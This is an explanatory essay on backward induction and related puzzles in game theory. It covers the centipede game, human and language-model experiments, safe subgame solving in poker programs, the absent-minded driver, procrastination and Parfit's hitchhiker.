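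This proof doesn't work for every game of perfect information. Even for the centipede, the result can fail if we judge a choice by what the player knew at the start instead of what the player knows on reaching the node. Aumann gives an example with three moves. In one state, Ann continues at move 1 and stops at move 3. In another, she stops at move 1 but would have continued at move 3. Bob plans to continue at move 2 and can't tell at the start which state he is in. Continuing would be a mistake in the first state but right in the second, so he doesn't yet know of a better plan. If Ann continues at move 1, he learns that he is in the first state and should stop. Aumann says he wrote out such a long proof of a simple idea because he and others had made mistakes in this area more than once.

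John Broome and Wlodek Rabinowicz defend backward induction in a similar way in *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999). They grant that a deviant first move could destroy the players' common belief in rationality. They assume only that the players start with this belief and keep it as long as nobody makes an irrational move. Suppose play has been rational up to move 3 and continuing there would also be rational. Bob would then still be rational at move 4 and stop, so Ann would get 3 instead of the 4 she could have had by stopping at move 3. Continuing at move 3 is therefore irrational after all. The same argument applies at move 2 and then at move 1.

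The difficulty with this defence is that an irrational move might benefit Ann. If continuing at move 1 convinced Bob that she was irrational, and he then continued with a probability above one third, she would do better on average than by stopping. It would be strange to call that choice irrational. Yet if it is rational, Bob still believes that Ann is rational, expects her to stop at move 3, and stops first. Broome and Rabinowicz show that the players can't both regard continuing as rational and keep trusting each other to be rational. This is weaker than showing that Ann would lose by continuing, since that depends on how Bob would interpret her move.

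### Treating past moves as evidence

Forward induction addresses that question. A player using it treats earlier moves as evidence of the mover's intentions and looks for the best explanation of them before predicting what comes next.

At move 2 of the four-move centipede, Bob can explain Ann's decision to continue without calling her irrational. She may have hoped that he would continue too, so that she could stop at move 3 and take 4. Or she may have planned to continue at move 3 as well, but that makes sense only if she expected him to accept 5 at move 4 when he could have 6. Ann is rational under both explanations, but only under the first does she also believe that Bob is rational. If Bob accepts the first explanation, he expects her to stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2. Ann can foresee this, so she stops at move 1.

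On this account, Binmore is right that Bob should learn something from Ann's deviation. Bob learns that she was too optimistic about him, and he still has every reason to stop.

Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi made this reasoning precise in 2002. A player strongly believes that the others are rational if the player keeps that belief for as long as the others' moves are consistent with it. Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that in games of perfect information without relevant ties, rational players with common strong belief in rationality reach the backward-induction outcome. Pacuit and Roy describe this as the dominant view of what backward induction requires. Guarino's *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (2023) obtains the same outcome with a forward-induction procedure that uses the players' rankings of the outcomes instead of exact payoffs.

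The two methods can still disagree about what a player should do after a surprise. Suppose we change the payoffs as follows:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Nobody stops | 5 | 3 |

By backward induction, each player should again stop at every move. Suppose that Ann continues at move 1 anyway. She has given up 3, and she can do better only if nobody stops, which gives her 5. If her choice was rational, she must intend to continue at move 3. By forward induction, Bob should therefore continue at move 2 and stop at move 4, which gives him 4. He would get only 2 by stopping at move 2, as he should by backward induction. Ann can see that Bob would never let her reach the 5, so she stops at move 1 under either method. But if she misjudges him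 and continues, Bob does better by using forward induction.

This advice still depends on Bob explaining Ann's move correctly. In the original game, Ann may have continued because she likes to share, or because she misread the payoffs. If these possibilities lead Bob to think she will continue again with probability greater than one third, he should continue too. Under strong belief, Bob prefers a rational explanation whenever one exists, but experiments are needed to test how well that assumption describes people.

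### McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the first well-known experiment in 1992, with students at the California Institute of Technology and Pasadena City College. Two piles of money, 40 cents and 10 cents, doubled every time a player continued. Whoever stopped took the larger pile. Each participant played ten games and met a new partner every time. In the basic four-move version, play went as follows:

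| Move | Player who stops gets | Other player gets | Share who stopped when they got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 | 7% |
| 2 | $0.80 | $0.20 | 38% |
| 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 | 65% |
| 4 | $3.20 | $0.80 | 75% |

If nobody stopped, the first player received $6.40 and the second $1.60. McKelvey and Palfrey also ran a version with stakes four times as high, and 15 percent of those games ended at move 1. In a six-move version, fewer than 1 percent did. Across all 662 games, only 37 ended at move 1 and 23 went to the end. Later experiments have found the same effect of length. According to *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), people stop later in longer games when the total payoff grows from move to move.

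Continuing usually earned more on average than stopping, so anyone who followed backward induction in this group would have earned less. At move 3, stopping paid $1.60, while continuing paid an average of 0.75 × $0.80 + 0.25 × $6.40 = $2.20. At move 2, stopping paid $0.80, while continuing and then stopping at move 4 paid an average of about $1.38. At move 1, stopping paid $0.40, while continuing and then stopping at move 3 paid an average of about $1.07.

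Beliefs about other people can therefore explain why selfish players continued at the first three moves. With piles that double, a selfish player expects to gain by continuing if the other player has more than a one-in-seven chance of continuing next. But beliefs can't explain continuing at move 4, because the other player has no more choices to make. A quarter of the players who got there continued anyway, either out of generosity or by mistake, which lost them $1.60 and gained their partner $5.60.

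McKelvey and Palfrey fitted a model in which some people always continue because they care about the other player, selfish people sometimes imitate them, and everyone makes mistakes that become rarer with practice. They estimated that about 5 percent of people are altruists of this kind. The model works much like the reputation models, with a few real altruists in place of tough stores. It doesn't show that selfish players worked out the benefits of imitation, because someone who looked only a move or two ahead and had noticed that partners often continue would behave in much the same way.

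### Chess players

If people continue because they can't reason backward, chess players should stop earlier than others. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested this in *Field Centipedes* (2009) by having chess players at tournaments play a six-move game once for substantial prizes. Sixty-nine percent of the games ended at move 1, including every game in which a grandmaster moved first.

A second experiment in the laboratory showed that skill at looking ahead was only part of the explanation. Students stopped at move 1 in about 3 percent of games against each other, but in about 30 percent of games where they moved first against chess players. The students in both groups presumably had similar foresight, so the difference must have come from how they saw their opponents. They probably expected chess players to stop at the next move, although they may also have felt less generous toward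 them. Chess players adjusted to their opponents too, stopping at move 1 in about 73 percent of games against each other but only about 38 percent of games against students.

In *Checkmate* (2011), Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff report a very different result. Only about 4 percent of chess players stopped at move 1 of a similar game, and none of the sixteen grandmasters did.

They also had the same players compete in Race to 100. In one version, the players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 90 can then win, because the opponent must leave it between 91 and 99. The same is true of 80, 70 and every multiple of ten down to 10, so the second player can force a win, whatever the opponent believes or cares about. The many chess players who solved this game were not systematically more likely than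 the others to stop early in the centipede game.

This is good evidence that people who continue in the centipede game needn't be bad at backward induction. Chess skill alone also can't explain the high rate of stopping in Palacios-Huerta and Volij's tournaments, since Levitt, List and Sadoff's players had that skill too. The gap between 69 and 4 percent is far too large to be chance.

The two groups may have behaved differently because they had different expectations of their opponents. If the piles double, a selfish player should stop at move 1 when the opponent has a 10 percent chance of continuing, and continue when that chance is 20 percent. A fairly small difference in expectations could therefore lead two groups with equal foresight to behave in opposite ways. Differences in generosity, or in how players understood the purpose of the experiment, could also have contributed. To separate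 these explanations, an experimenter would have to ask players what they expected their opponents to do and measure how much they cared about their opponents' payoffs.

### Language models that answer without reasoning

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (October 2026), Saponara, Abels and colleagues gave two six-move centipede games to eight language models. A pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 at each move. Whoever takes it gets three quarters and the other player gets the rest, so the first player can take 30 at move 1, and the second can take 180 at move 6. If the second player passes at move 6, both players get nothing in the "zero-end" game and split the pot equally in the "fair-end" game. An equal share is worth less than 180, so by backward induction the first player should take the pot at move 1 in both games.

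The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, asked them to answer with a single letter, X to take the pot or Y to pass, and recorded how likely each model was to give each letter. They asked about every move separately, telling the model that both players had passed until then. This gave them a complete strategy for each model, including choices at moves that its own earlier answers would have kept the game from reaching.

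- GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took the pot almost every time at most moves.
- GPT-5.4 always took it from move 3 onward.
- GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama-3.3-70B became less likely to take it at move 4, and again at move 6 in the fair-end game.
- GPT-5.1 passed at every move in the fair-end game. In the zero-end game, it became much more likely to take the pot in the second half.

The models that came closest to backward induction may not have understood the game. Saponara and colleagues gave all eight models the comprehension test from an earlier experiment with people. Most passed more than 97 percent of the time, but GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen3.5-9B passed less than 23 percent of the time. Two of the three models that nearly always took the pot were among those that usually failed. A model that always picks the larger share on offer would give the same answers as one that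 had worked backward from move 6. Gemma is a better candidate for foresight, but its answers also fit the simpler rule.

GPT-5.1's choice at move 6 of the fair-end game is easier to interpret. The game is about to end, so neither beliefs about the other player nor a failure to look ahead can explain it. The model gave up 180 for a smaller, equal share, much as a quarter of McKelvey and Palfrey's players gave up money at their last move. It behaved differently in the zero-end game, where passing at move 6 would leave both players with nothing, which suggests that the ending affected its answers.

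People in the earlier experiment (164 in the zero-end game and 162 in the fair-end game) also responded to the ending, but most models hardly did. The models were far more predictable than people. In a further test, Saponara and colleagues told each model how a real participant had divided points with a stranger and asked it to act accordingly. Models given more generous profiles were generally less likely to take the pot. The average gap between the models' and people's chances of taking it fell from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end game and from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end game. Even so, flipping a coin at every move would have matched people in the zero-end game better than six of the eight models did.

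These results describe what the models do when they have to answer immediately. They don't show whether the same models could solve the game with time to reason, or whether they would still pass after solving it.

Someone who plays against a language model also needs to predict how it will behave. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, studied these predictions in a different game. Three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone expects everyone else to reason without limit, they all choose 0. The 72 students in the experiment chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who chose 0 against the models said they expected the models to reason well and to cooperate. The models, both 2023 versions, actually chose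 50.

In that game, both expectations led the students to the same number. In the centipede game, they would lead to opposite choices. A player who expects the model to reason backward selfishly should stop at move 1, while one who expects it to cooperate should continue.

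## Hidden information and the absent-minded driver

Both players in the centipede game see every move, though they may disagree about what a surprising one means. In card games and most negotiations, people have to choose without knowing everything that has happened so far. Game theorists describe what a player knows with information sets, which are groups of nodes that the player cannot tell apart. She must make the same choice at every node in a set, or choose at random with the same probabilities. In a game with perfect information, every information set contains a single node.

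Backward induction can still work when some facts are hidden. The walker in the first section couldn't see tomorrow's weather, but she could still decide about the waterproof before deciding about the newspaper, because the chance of rain after each forecast didn't depend on what anyone chose. Backward induction becomes difficult when an opponent knows the hidden fact and acts on it.

### The Coin Toss game

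*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a small two-player zero-sum game. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. She can sell the coin, for a payoff of 0.5 if it landed heads and −0.5 if it landed tails, or let player 2 guess how it landed. She loses 1 if he guesses right and wins 1 if he guesses wrong.

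Player 2 moves last, so backward induction would begin with his guess. His information set contains two nodes, one for heads and one for tails. To find the better guess, he needs to know how likely heads is once player 1 has chosen not to sell. That probability depends on her strategy, which backward induction hasn't reached yet.

If he always guessed heads, she would sell the coin for 0.5 on heads and win 1 by letting him guess on tails, for an average of 0.75. If he always guessed tails, she would win 1 by letting him guess on heads and sell for −0.5 on tails, for an average of 0.25. If he guessed each side half the time, she could also average 0.25.

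Suppose he guesses heads with probability h. Letting him guess is worth 1 − 2h to player 1 if the coin lands heads and 2h − 1 if it lands tails. To keep her from gaining by refusing to sell, he needs 1 − 2h to be at most 0.5 and 2h − 1 to be at most −0.5. Only h = 0.25 meets both conditions. Player 1 then averages 0, and he can't push her any lower, because she can get that much by always selling.

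If the sale prices are swapped, so that heads sells for −0.5 and tails for 0.5, the same calculation gives h = 0.75. Player 2 still has the same two nodes, options and payoffs, but his best strategy has changed because of the prices in a sale he takes no part in.

In equilibrium, player 1 lets player 2 guess equally often on heads and tails, so both guesses are worth the same to him. Unlike a chess player with two equally good moves, he has to choose between them with exactly the right probabilities, or player 1 will change her strategy to take advantage.

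### Strategies and beliefs together

Player 2's best guess depends on his belief about the coin, his belief depends on player 1's strategy, and her best strategy depends on his guess. A belief assigns a probability to each node in an information set. The sequential equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson used for the chain store handles this circularity by specifying strategies and beliefs together. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, call this combination an assessment. Each choice must be best given the player's beliefs, even at information sets that play never reaches. Bayes' rule can't settle the beliefs there, so they must be the limit of the beliefs it would give if everyone made occasional mistakes and those mistakes became rarer and rarer.

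In one sequential equilibrium of Coin Toss, player 1 lets player 2 guess with probability one half, whether the coin lands heads or tails. Player 2 believes that heads and tails are equally likely and guesses heads 25 percent of the time.

Sequential equilibrium also rules out empty threats that subgame perfection allows. Suppose the entrant in the entry game can open a large shop or a small one, and the incumbent learns only that the entrant has entered. The incumbent still gets 2 by accommodating and 0 by fighting. But its two decision nodes now share an information set, so neither begins a subgame, and "stay out, fight" is subgame perfect. It isn't a sequential equilibrium, because fighting is worse for the incumbent whatever it believes about the shop's size.

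Konicki and colleagues call the condition on beliefs at unreached information sets unintuitive and hard to verify, and their algorithm uses a weaker one. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, express backward induction as an axiom for games with hidden information. The axiom requires every solution to include an equilibrium in which each choice remains best even if the other players make tiny mistakes.

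These definitions can be used to check a solution, but they don't give a last node to start from when looking for one. Poker programs usually work on all the information sets at once, using counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays against itself many times, records how much better each action would have done at each information set, and shifts probability toward the actions that would have done better. In two-player games with strictly opposed interests, its average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

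### Solving the end of a poker hand

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve at once. Programs therefore compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then improve the part they reach during play. Brown and Sandholm use Coin Toss to show how trying to improve one part can make the overall strategy worse.

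In the blueprint, player 1 lets player 2 guess three quarters of the time on heads and half the time on tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise gives up, losing 1. Player 2 could clearly do better. Against this strategy, player 1 can average 0.5 by selling on heads and letting player 2 guess on tails.

The obvious way for player 2 to improve his strategy is to assume that player 1 has followed the blueprint, but this can leave him worse off. Brown and Sandholm call it unsafe solving. Under that assumption, heads is 60 percent likely when he comes to guess, so he always guesses heads. Player 1 can then depart from the blueprint and let him guess only on tails, which gives her an average of 0.75.

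Safe methods make no assumption about how player 1 got there. They calculate the most she could get against the blueprint by letting player 2 guess, which is 0 on heads and 0.5 on tails. They then look for a strategy for player 2 that gives her no more in either case, so she can't gain from the change whatever she did earlier. If player 2 never gives up, any probability of guessing heads from 50 to 75 percent is safe. A method called maxmargin chooses 62.5 percent, which lowers both of her values by 0.25.

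This still leaves out the option to sell. Player 1 can already get 0.5 by selling when the coin lands heads, so player 2 loses nothing by letting her get up to 0.5 from his guess in that case. He can therefore guess tails more often, which reduces what she gets when the coin lands tails. Brown and Sandholm's own method uses this slack. But a program that will re-solve several parts of the game separately has to divide the slack among them, because using all of it in each part could make the whole strategy unsafe.

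| Player 2's strategy | Chance of guessing heads | Most player 1 can average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50%, giving up 25% | 0.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | 0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | 0.375 |
| Best strategy, allowing for the sale | 25% | 0 |

These techniques were a key part of Libratus, the first program to defeat top human players at heads-up no-limit hold'em. Safety limits how much a program could lose to a perfect opponent, but it doesn't guarantee better results against the opponents the program actually meets. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) reports that unsafe solving did well and maxmargin did badly in matches between programs at the card game Goofspiel.

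The safety argument also needs the opponent's gain to equal the program's loss, which is no longer true with three players. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example where a program's new strategy wins a point from one opponent and loses a point to another. The program's total is unchanged, but the opponent who lost a point now has a reason to change strategy, so the three strategies no longer form an equilibrium. The problem can be detected from the gain of the opponent who won a point, but not by checking how much the opponent who lost a point could get, because changing strategy would only win that point back.

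Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, re-solved parts of the game without any such guarantee. Li and Huang provide a test that a program can run on each new strategy. If the strategy fails, the program keeps the blueprint. The test blocked every harmful change in their experiments with simplified poker, but it also rejected some harmless ones. In three-player Leduc poker, it rejected 14 percent of the changes made by the standard method, although only 2 percent were harmful.

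### Games with much more hidden information

A Texas hold'em player has one of only 1,326 possible hands. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and a single information set may contain a million positions or more. The usual poker methods would also have to include the positions the opponent considers possible, those the opponent thinks the player considers possible, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm calculate in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) that this can amount to 10¹⁸ positions. In one of their examples, two quite different positions are connected only through nine levels of such reasoning.

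Their program, Obscuro, cuts the chain short by discarding any position if it knows that the opponent knows that it has ruled that position out. Some discarded positions could still matter in theory, so the method isn't strictly sound, but Obscuro beat the top-ranked human 16 games to 4 running on consumer hardware.

The board game Stratego has even more hidden information, with over 10³³ possible arrangements of the pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego by playing against itself. During a game, it uses a neural network to generate likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out possible moves against them, and adjusts its strategy for the current move. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history.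 Training cost a few thousand dollars.

Self-play has also succeeded in a game where players don't take turns. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play a real-time strategy game, using four graphics processors for seven days. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

None of these programs has a guarantee like the one for checkers. Their occasional losses don't prove that they play badly, since good play with hidden information involves bluffing and risk, and even a perfect player would lose some games. A better test is whether an opponent can find a weakness and keep exploiting it. Niemeijer had three weeks to do this against a program that didn't adapt to him, and failed. A stronger opponent might still succeed, just as one might have against Chinook before the checkers proof.

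### A driver who can't remember

A player can also lose information she once had. Suppose a woman puts her passport in the left or right drawer, and will later look in one drawer without remembering which she used. Finding it is worth 2 on the right and 1 on the left, and missing it is worth 0. If she checks each decision separately, she will find no reason to change the plan "put it left, look left", because changing only one decision means missing the passport, even though "put it right, look right" is the better plan.

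Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, point out that this can't happen to a single decision-maker who remembers everything. If that decision-maker also has sensible beliefs, checking one decision at a time leads to the best plan. Their most famous example shows how badly this method can fail when the decision-maker forgets.

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. He has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

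A driver with a good memory would leave at the second exit, and would therefore continue at the first. The absent-minded driver can't settle the second exit first, because both exits are in the same information set and his plan must treat them alike. Always leaving gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so his expected payoff is

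p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

He then sets off and comes to an exit. He knew this would happen, and unlike someone who abandons a plan because of a change in preferences, he wants exactly what he wanted before. But he now has to consider where he is. In 300 trips, he would see the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so he is at the first with probability 0.6. If he continues with some new probability p from here on, he expects

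0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p).

His original plan, p = 2/3, gives an expected payoff of 1.6, while p = 1/3 gives 1.8, so he seems to have a reason to make himself more likely to exit than he planned.

A driver who follows this reasoning would do so at every exit, including the first. If he continued only a third of the time, he would average 1 per trip. He would also reach the second exit less often, so his belief of 0.6 would be wrong. Piccione and Rubinstein find that his choice and his belief are consistent with each other only if he continues with probability 4/9, which yields about 1.19 per trip.

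### Aumann, Hart and Perry's reply

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no paradox. At an exit, the driver can decide only what to do there. He can't also decide what to do at the other exit, so he should take his behaviour there as given. If he continues there with probability 2/3, his options are:

- Leaving now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing now is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

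Leaving and continuing are worth the same, so he has no reason to change his plan. This is true only of the best plan. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + p). Leaving is then worth 4p/(1 + p) and continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p), which are equal only when p is 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved in their original paper that the best plan always passes this kind of test. But in some problems other plans pass it too, such as the plan to use the left drawer. If the driver can't choose at random, no plan passes. If he plans always to continue, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving is worth 2 and continuing 1. If he plans always to leave, he must be at the first exit, where he should continue.

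### What remains disputed

In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should assume that changing his mind at one exit is no evidence about what he does at the other. He is the same person at both exits and can't tell them apart, so if he accepts an argument at one, he should accept it at the other.

*Causal decision theory* evaluates a choice by what it causes, so the driver treats his choice at the other exit as fixed. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates a choice by what he should expect if he makes it, so he assumes he will do the same at both exits. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs each theory with its own rule for forming beliefs. The causal driver gives each exit he might see its own weight, as in the calculation that gave 0.6. The evidential driver gives each possible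 trip the same weight however many exits it passes, which gives the original formula, 4p − 3p². Both drivers arrive at p = 2/3.

Other combinations don't. In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2024) argue that a driver who sees an exit learns that he didn't already leave at the first one. In one of their models, he updates on this and should continue with probability 0.53. They defend the update by showing that a driver who updates differently could be led to accept bets, some offered at every exit, that together are sure to lose him money.

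Years earlier, a commenter on Wei Dai's post, also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), had reached the same figure but rejected it as a guide to driving because it double-counts a trip past both exits. The objection seems right, since a bet offered at every exit pays twice on such a trip, but the driver gets home or to the motel only once.

| How the driver decides at an exit | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
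|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original plan | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Changes only this choice, believing 0.6 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Changes both choices, with trips past both exits counted twice | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Changes the rest of the plan until choice and belief agree | 4/9 | 1.19 |

The economist Itzhak Gilboa would avoid the problem by changing the model. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, he argues that an information set should never contain two nodes on the same path. The driver becomes two agents with the same interests, and chance decides which of them reaches the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this is a different problem. In Gilboa's game, one agent could always exit and the other always continue, for an average payoff of 2, but a driver who can't tell the exits apart can't do that.

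Wei Dai recommends that the driver remember the best plan, or work it out again at each exit, and follow it. This gives the highest average payoff. Dai's reservation is that it never uses the probability of being at the first exit, which seems as if it should matter. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that a driver who can commit in advance should commit to the best plan. They remain unsure what counts as rational for a driver who reconsiders at the exit, and think the answer depends on details the standard model leaves out, such as whether he can change his plan more than once.

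## Procrastination, Parfit's hitchhiker and choices that others foresee

Unlike the absent-minded driver, who forgets where he is but wants the same thing all evening, many people remember their plan but no longer want to follow it when the time comes. As with the walker who limited her risk of getting wet, backward induction can still predict what they will do, but it may not lead to the plan they preferred at the start.

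### Four Saturdays

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) describe someone who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films improve each week, so the one they miss is worth 3 to them on the first Saturday, then 5, 8 and 13. The reward for finishing the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday they choose.

On each Saturday, this person counts that day's cost in full and later costs at half. A month in advance she would choose the first Saturday, because halving all four costs doesn't change their order. But when the first Saturday arrives, writing that day costs 3, while writing a week later seems to cost only 2.5. What she does then depends on whether she foresees her own later choices.

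If she doesn't, she plans to write next week and goes to the film. On the second Saturday she compares 5 with half of 8, and on the third she compares 8 with half of 13, so she puts the report off both times. She finally writes it on the fourth Saturday and misses the best film, which is worth 13 to her.

If she does foresee her later choices, she can work backward:

- On the fourth Saturday she has to write.
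- On the third she would compare 8 with 6.5 and put it off.
- On the second, putting it off would therefore mean writing on the fourth. That seems to cost 6.5, which is more than 5, so she writes.
- On the first she can rely on herself to write next week. That seems to cost 2.5, which is less than 3, so she goes to the film.

She writes on the second Saturday, at a cost of 5. Someone with stable preferences would write on the first.

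The economist Robert Strotz analysed this kind of conflict in 1956, and O'Donoghue and Rabin credit him and Robert Pollak with setting out the two assumptions about foresight. A *naive* chooser expects her later selves to want what she wants now. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what they will do and picks her best action given that prediction. Philosophers also discuss *resolute* choice, in which a person carries out a plan that was best when she made it, even if she later prefers something else. A resolute person who had planned a month ahead would write on the first Saturday.

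Sophistication helps with the report, but it can also do harm. Suppose the same person has a ticket for one of four films, shown one each Saturday, which she values at 3, 5, 8 and 13. The pleasure is now immediate, and she counts later pleasures at half their value. On the third Saturday she would take 8 over half of 13. Foreseeing this, on the second she would take 5 over half of 8, and so on the first she takes 3 over half of 5. Waiting unravels from the end, as cooperation does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and she sees the worst film.

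| Chooser | Writes the report | Uses the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences | First Saturday, costs 3 | Fourth Saturday, worth 13 |
| Naive | Fourth Saturday, costs 13 | Third Saturday, worth 8 |
| Sophisticated | Second Saturday, costs 5 | First Saturday, worth 3 |

Halving is a strong bias, but a weak one can do as much damage when there are many chances to give in. Suppose the effort a task requires grows 5 percent every day for 30 days, and someone gives later effort 90 percent of the weight of effort today. Waiting one more day always looks better, because 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945. A naive person waits until the last day, when the task takes about four times the original effort. A sophisticated person acts on day 3, when it takes 10 percent more, because she foresees that skipping that day would mean waiting three more, and 0.9 × 1.05³ is above 1. If a reward grows at the same rate,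 the naive person does better. She takes it on day 28, when it has grown to 3.7 times its original size, while the sophisticated person takes it on day 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, in general, a small bias can severely harm only naive people when costs are immediate, and only sophisticated people when rewards are immediate.

Foresight can even make someone act too early. In another of their examples, a student has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday and will miss a different sports broadcast each day. The paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 otherwise, and missing the broadcast subtracts 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Saturday is best, with a net value of 10. But she knows that on Saturday she would put the paper off until Sunday, for a net value of 5, so she writes it on Friday and gets 9.

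O'Donoghue and Rabin think people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. Someone who joins a savings club that locks up her money until Christmas must expect to be tempted to spend it, but someone who fails to quit smoking today and is sure of managing it tomorrow doesn't foresee that he will be tempted again. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* describes an experiment on both what people chose and how they valued their options. Most participants were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. If that is typical, backward induction poorly describes how people handle their own changing preferences, even where it would give them good advice.

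### Stopping at any moment

With four Saturdays, backward induction can start from the last one and step back to the one before it. A smoker can quit at any moment, so there is no moment just before the last one to step back to. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (Jin and Yang, 2026) proposes a definition of sophisticated stopping that also covers such cases.

Their procedure starts with the naive answer and repeatedly shortens the deadline. With the cinema ticket, the naive person stops on the third Saturday. Someone who knows this about herself can treat the third Saturday as the deadline, and would then stop on the second. Someone who knows she would stop on the second treats that Saturday as the deadline and stops on the first. The procedure ends there, with the same answer as backward induction.

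In continuous time, the search may take infinitely many steps. Jin and Yang give an example where the successive answers are 2, 1½, 1⅓ and so on, approaching 1. But at time ½ the agent would rather stop at once than at any later time up to 1, so the search has to start again from 1. They prove that the search always has a unique end point, which is also the latest time the agent can reach without wanting to stop on the way. If the agent discounts the future in a way that makes it less impatient about longer delays, the limit of the successive answers is already the right one.

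However, this solution can differ from backward induction even when there are only a few dates. In the report example, before the last Saturday, writing at once never looks better than every later date. The procedure therefore stops immediately at the fourth Saturday, the date a procrastinator would choose. This is arguably a mistake, because the procedure compares today with all the remaining dates, including those on which the later self would refuse to write. Jin and Yang find it more natural to include them all. Strotz's approach seems better for someone who foresees her own delays, because on the second Saturday she knows she won't write on the third.

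### A ride out of the desert

Backward induction can work out badly even for someone whose preferences never change, as in a case the philosopher Derek Parfit described in 1984. A selfish traveller who can't lie convincingly is stranded in a desert, and the only other driver will take him to town if he promises to pay her when they arrive. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* sets the payment at $1,000 and the value of his life at $1,000,000, and makes the driver an expert at reading faces.

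Once the traveller is in town, paying costs him $1,000 and gets him nothing, so he won't pay. The driver can see this in his face and leaves him in the desert. Peter and Mary's game in the first section had the same structure, but here the person who can't be trusted dies. Deciding in the desert to pay doesn't help because, as Parfit pointed out, the traveller can't decide to do something he already knows he won't do.

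The driver only needs to be slightly better than chance at judging whether the traveller will pay. Suppose she judges correctly with probability a. A traveller who would pay can expect a × 999,000, and one who wouldn't can expect (1 − a) × 1,000,000, so being the kind of person who pays is better if a is above about 50.03 percent. Nearly everyone therefore agrees that the traveller would be better off if he were going to pay. They disagree about how a rational person could become someone who will pay, and about whether paying would then be rational.

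### Contracts and resolutions

The traveller could change what he will want to do in town. If he signs a contract with a $2,000 penalty for not paying, he will pay, and the driver will take him. This answer is attractive because it leaves backward induction intact. By reasoning backward, he can see that he should sign, just as the incumbent in the entry game can see that it should make accommodation ruinous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives several examples, including Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast, and a worker who joins a savings plan with a withdrawal penalty. If she hates breaking promises, she can also promise a friend that she will save.

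But the hitchhiker has no access to a lawyer in the desert, and commitments of this kind take time and money. The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a case that rules them out. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, and you may not use contracts, hypnotists or similar tricks to make yourself intend to. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so drinking will be pointless. If you can see that tonight, it is hard to form the intention, even though most people would drink the toxin for a million dollars.

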